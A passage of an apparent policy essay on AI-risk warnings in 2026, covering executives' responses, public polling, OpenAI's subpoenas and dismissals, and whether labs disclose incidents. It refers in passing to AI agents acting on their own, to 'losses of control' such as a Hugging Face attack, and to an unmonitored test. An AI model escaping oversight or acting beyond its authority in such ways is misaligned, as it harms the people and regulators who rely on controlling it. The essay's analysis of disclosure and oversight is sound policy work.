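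But Altman had already spoken to US officials about pacing AI, and more than 1,000 lab employees had raised the idea in July. Amodei may have been working on his essay for weeks. Coxon's posts could still have affected the timing, because an executive who stayed silent that week would have seemed indifferent to his own staff's fears. The evaluators who had complained about their terms at OpenAI seem more likely than Coxon to have prompted Amodei's most concrete promise, which was to give outside evaluators long-term access.

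Altman also said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because of safety concerns, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Politico*. Postponing a listing is more costly than giving a speech, but a company can also have financial reasons to do it.

OpenAI adopted its new safety requirements before Axios published its November article, so the article cannot have caused them. The employees who spoke to Axios might have argued for the same changes inside the company, but only OpenAI's internal records could show whether that influenced the decision.

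### Objections to public warnings

According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called fears about unsafe models a distraction and rejected them as an argument for regulation. He also said that "we have to shut the labs down" if the models prove unsafe, and that a lab whose model caused damage would face "incredible" civil and criminal liability. Huang has a large commercial interest in the labs' growth because Nvidia sells them chips. His argument still deserves an answer, since liability can give a company a strong reason to be careful without new rules.

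Huang's preferred remedy works only if somebody can prove what the company did. A court deciding whether a lab ignored an alarm would need the lab's logs, and probably an employee who could explain them. The remedy therefore depends on the kind of disclosure that whistleblowers and investigators provide. Huang's objection is stronger against general predictions of doom, which give a court nothing to examine.

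President Trump rejects the warnings, arguing that slowing down would help China and that "whoever wins AI wins". If only American labs slowed down, their lead over Chinese labs would shrink, and the most capable models might belong to companies that publish less about safety. Critics of the labs cannot dismiss this objection, because few of them can promise that China would slow down too. American labs would also struggle to agree on a joint slowdown because, as Kommersant points out, it could look like illegal collusion.

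But the administration has not treated the race as all-important. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Voters are also divided. According to IRTAFAX, almost half of Trump's voters thought the United States should keep up with other countries even if that meant taking risks. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of all Americans thought safe development mattered more than staying ahead, and 23% disagreed.

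The argument about China also applies to slowdowns, not to disclosure in general. An engineer who reports that nobody was monitoring a test is asking the lab to switch the monitoring back on, which would delay it by at most a day or so.

Other critics worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing or will soon do, such as destroying jobs or helping criminals. The polls show no sign of this among the public. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024, and Gallup (2026) found 79%, up from 73% a year earlier. Worry about jobs therefore grew over much the same period as worry about extinction. Even after Coxon's posts, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents acting on their own, while 33% said the reverse.

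These polls measure what people worry about, not how journalists and legislators spend their time. A committee that holds a hearing on runaway agents may postpone one on chatbots and children, and a poll would not show that.

Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon never told readers what to do about the danger, and that posts like his leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. Jain's survey gives this some support, since nearly everyone who said in June that extinction was likely still ranked other issues above it. An insider who wants more than attention should probably attach a specific request to a warning, such as the release of a named document or support for a particular bill.

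### How labs can respond by closing up

A lab can also make its critics' work harder. In the best-known example, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project in 2025, during its legal dispute with Elon Musk, who was challenging the company's plan to change its structure. Encode was campaigning for SB 53 at the time. Encode's Nathan Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

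Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a legal brief on Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who funded the group and whether it was coordinating with Musk. This is a reasonable explanation for asking about money, but it explains much less well why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages to legislators about a state bill. The explanation is also weaker in the case of the Midas Project, which had not joined the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the subpoenas, which suggests that staff could still object to company decisions under their own names in 2025.

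OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 gave employees a clear reason to be more careful about leaking. Yet Axios found many unnamed sources less than two months later. The dismissals did not stop leaks, though they may have made them vaguer.

Labs can also keep information from their own staff, for example by limiting who may read incident reports or test results. This would reduce the number of employees who could leak the information, but also the number who could notice a mistake. OpenAI's teams already shared too little information before the Hugging Face attack. No good public evidence shows whether either company has restricted internal access since then.

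Evaluators have mostly gained more access since the summer, going from METR's six days at OpenAI to weeks or months at both companies. So far, the labs seem to have responded to criticism by giving chosen organisations more access while giving their own employees more reason to stay quiet.

### Whether the next incident will become public

Publicity could make a lab less willing to disclose its next incident. Suppose disclosure would do the lab 10 units of harm through lawsuits and lost trust, while being caught hiding the incident would do 40. A lab that cared only about limiting this harm would disclose the incident if it put the chance of discovery above 25%. If hostile coverage doubled the harm from disclosure to 20, the lab would stay silent unless that chance was above 50%. Whistleblowers and researchers who trace agents online give labs more reason to disclose, because they make discovery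 more likely.

Events in 2026 support both halves of this reasoning. Anthropic looked for incidents of its own and published them even though OpenAI was receiving very bad press at the time. It may have expected that someone would eventually ask. OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki while it dealt with the Hugging Face attack, according to the people who spoke to Reuters. This is the closest there is to direct evidence that publicity about one incident can delay disclosure of another, but it comes from unnamed sources.

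California's lawsuit may make lawyers at every lab more cautious, because the state relies partly on what OpenAI volunteered in its October report. By the state's count, OpenAI had disclosed only about a third of its losses of control, but that figure covers one company and does not show whether the share changed after the attack became public. Measuring a change would require a list of the incidents labs had kept secret, which regulators could compile only by comparing the companies' internal records with their announcements.

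Compulsory reporting would leave less to the lab's judgement. Lau and colleagues note that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for compulsory reporting nationally, and SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. But a lab still has to notice an incident and decide whether it meets the legal definition. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a lab with a similar incident next year could argue that it didn't have to report it.
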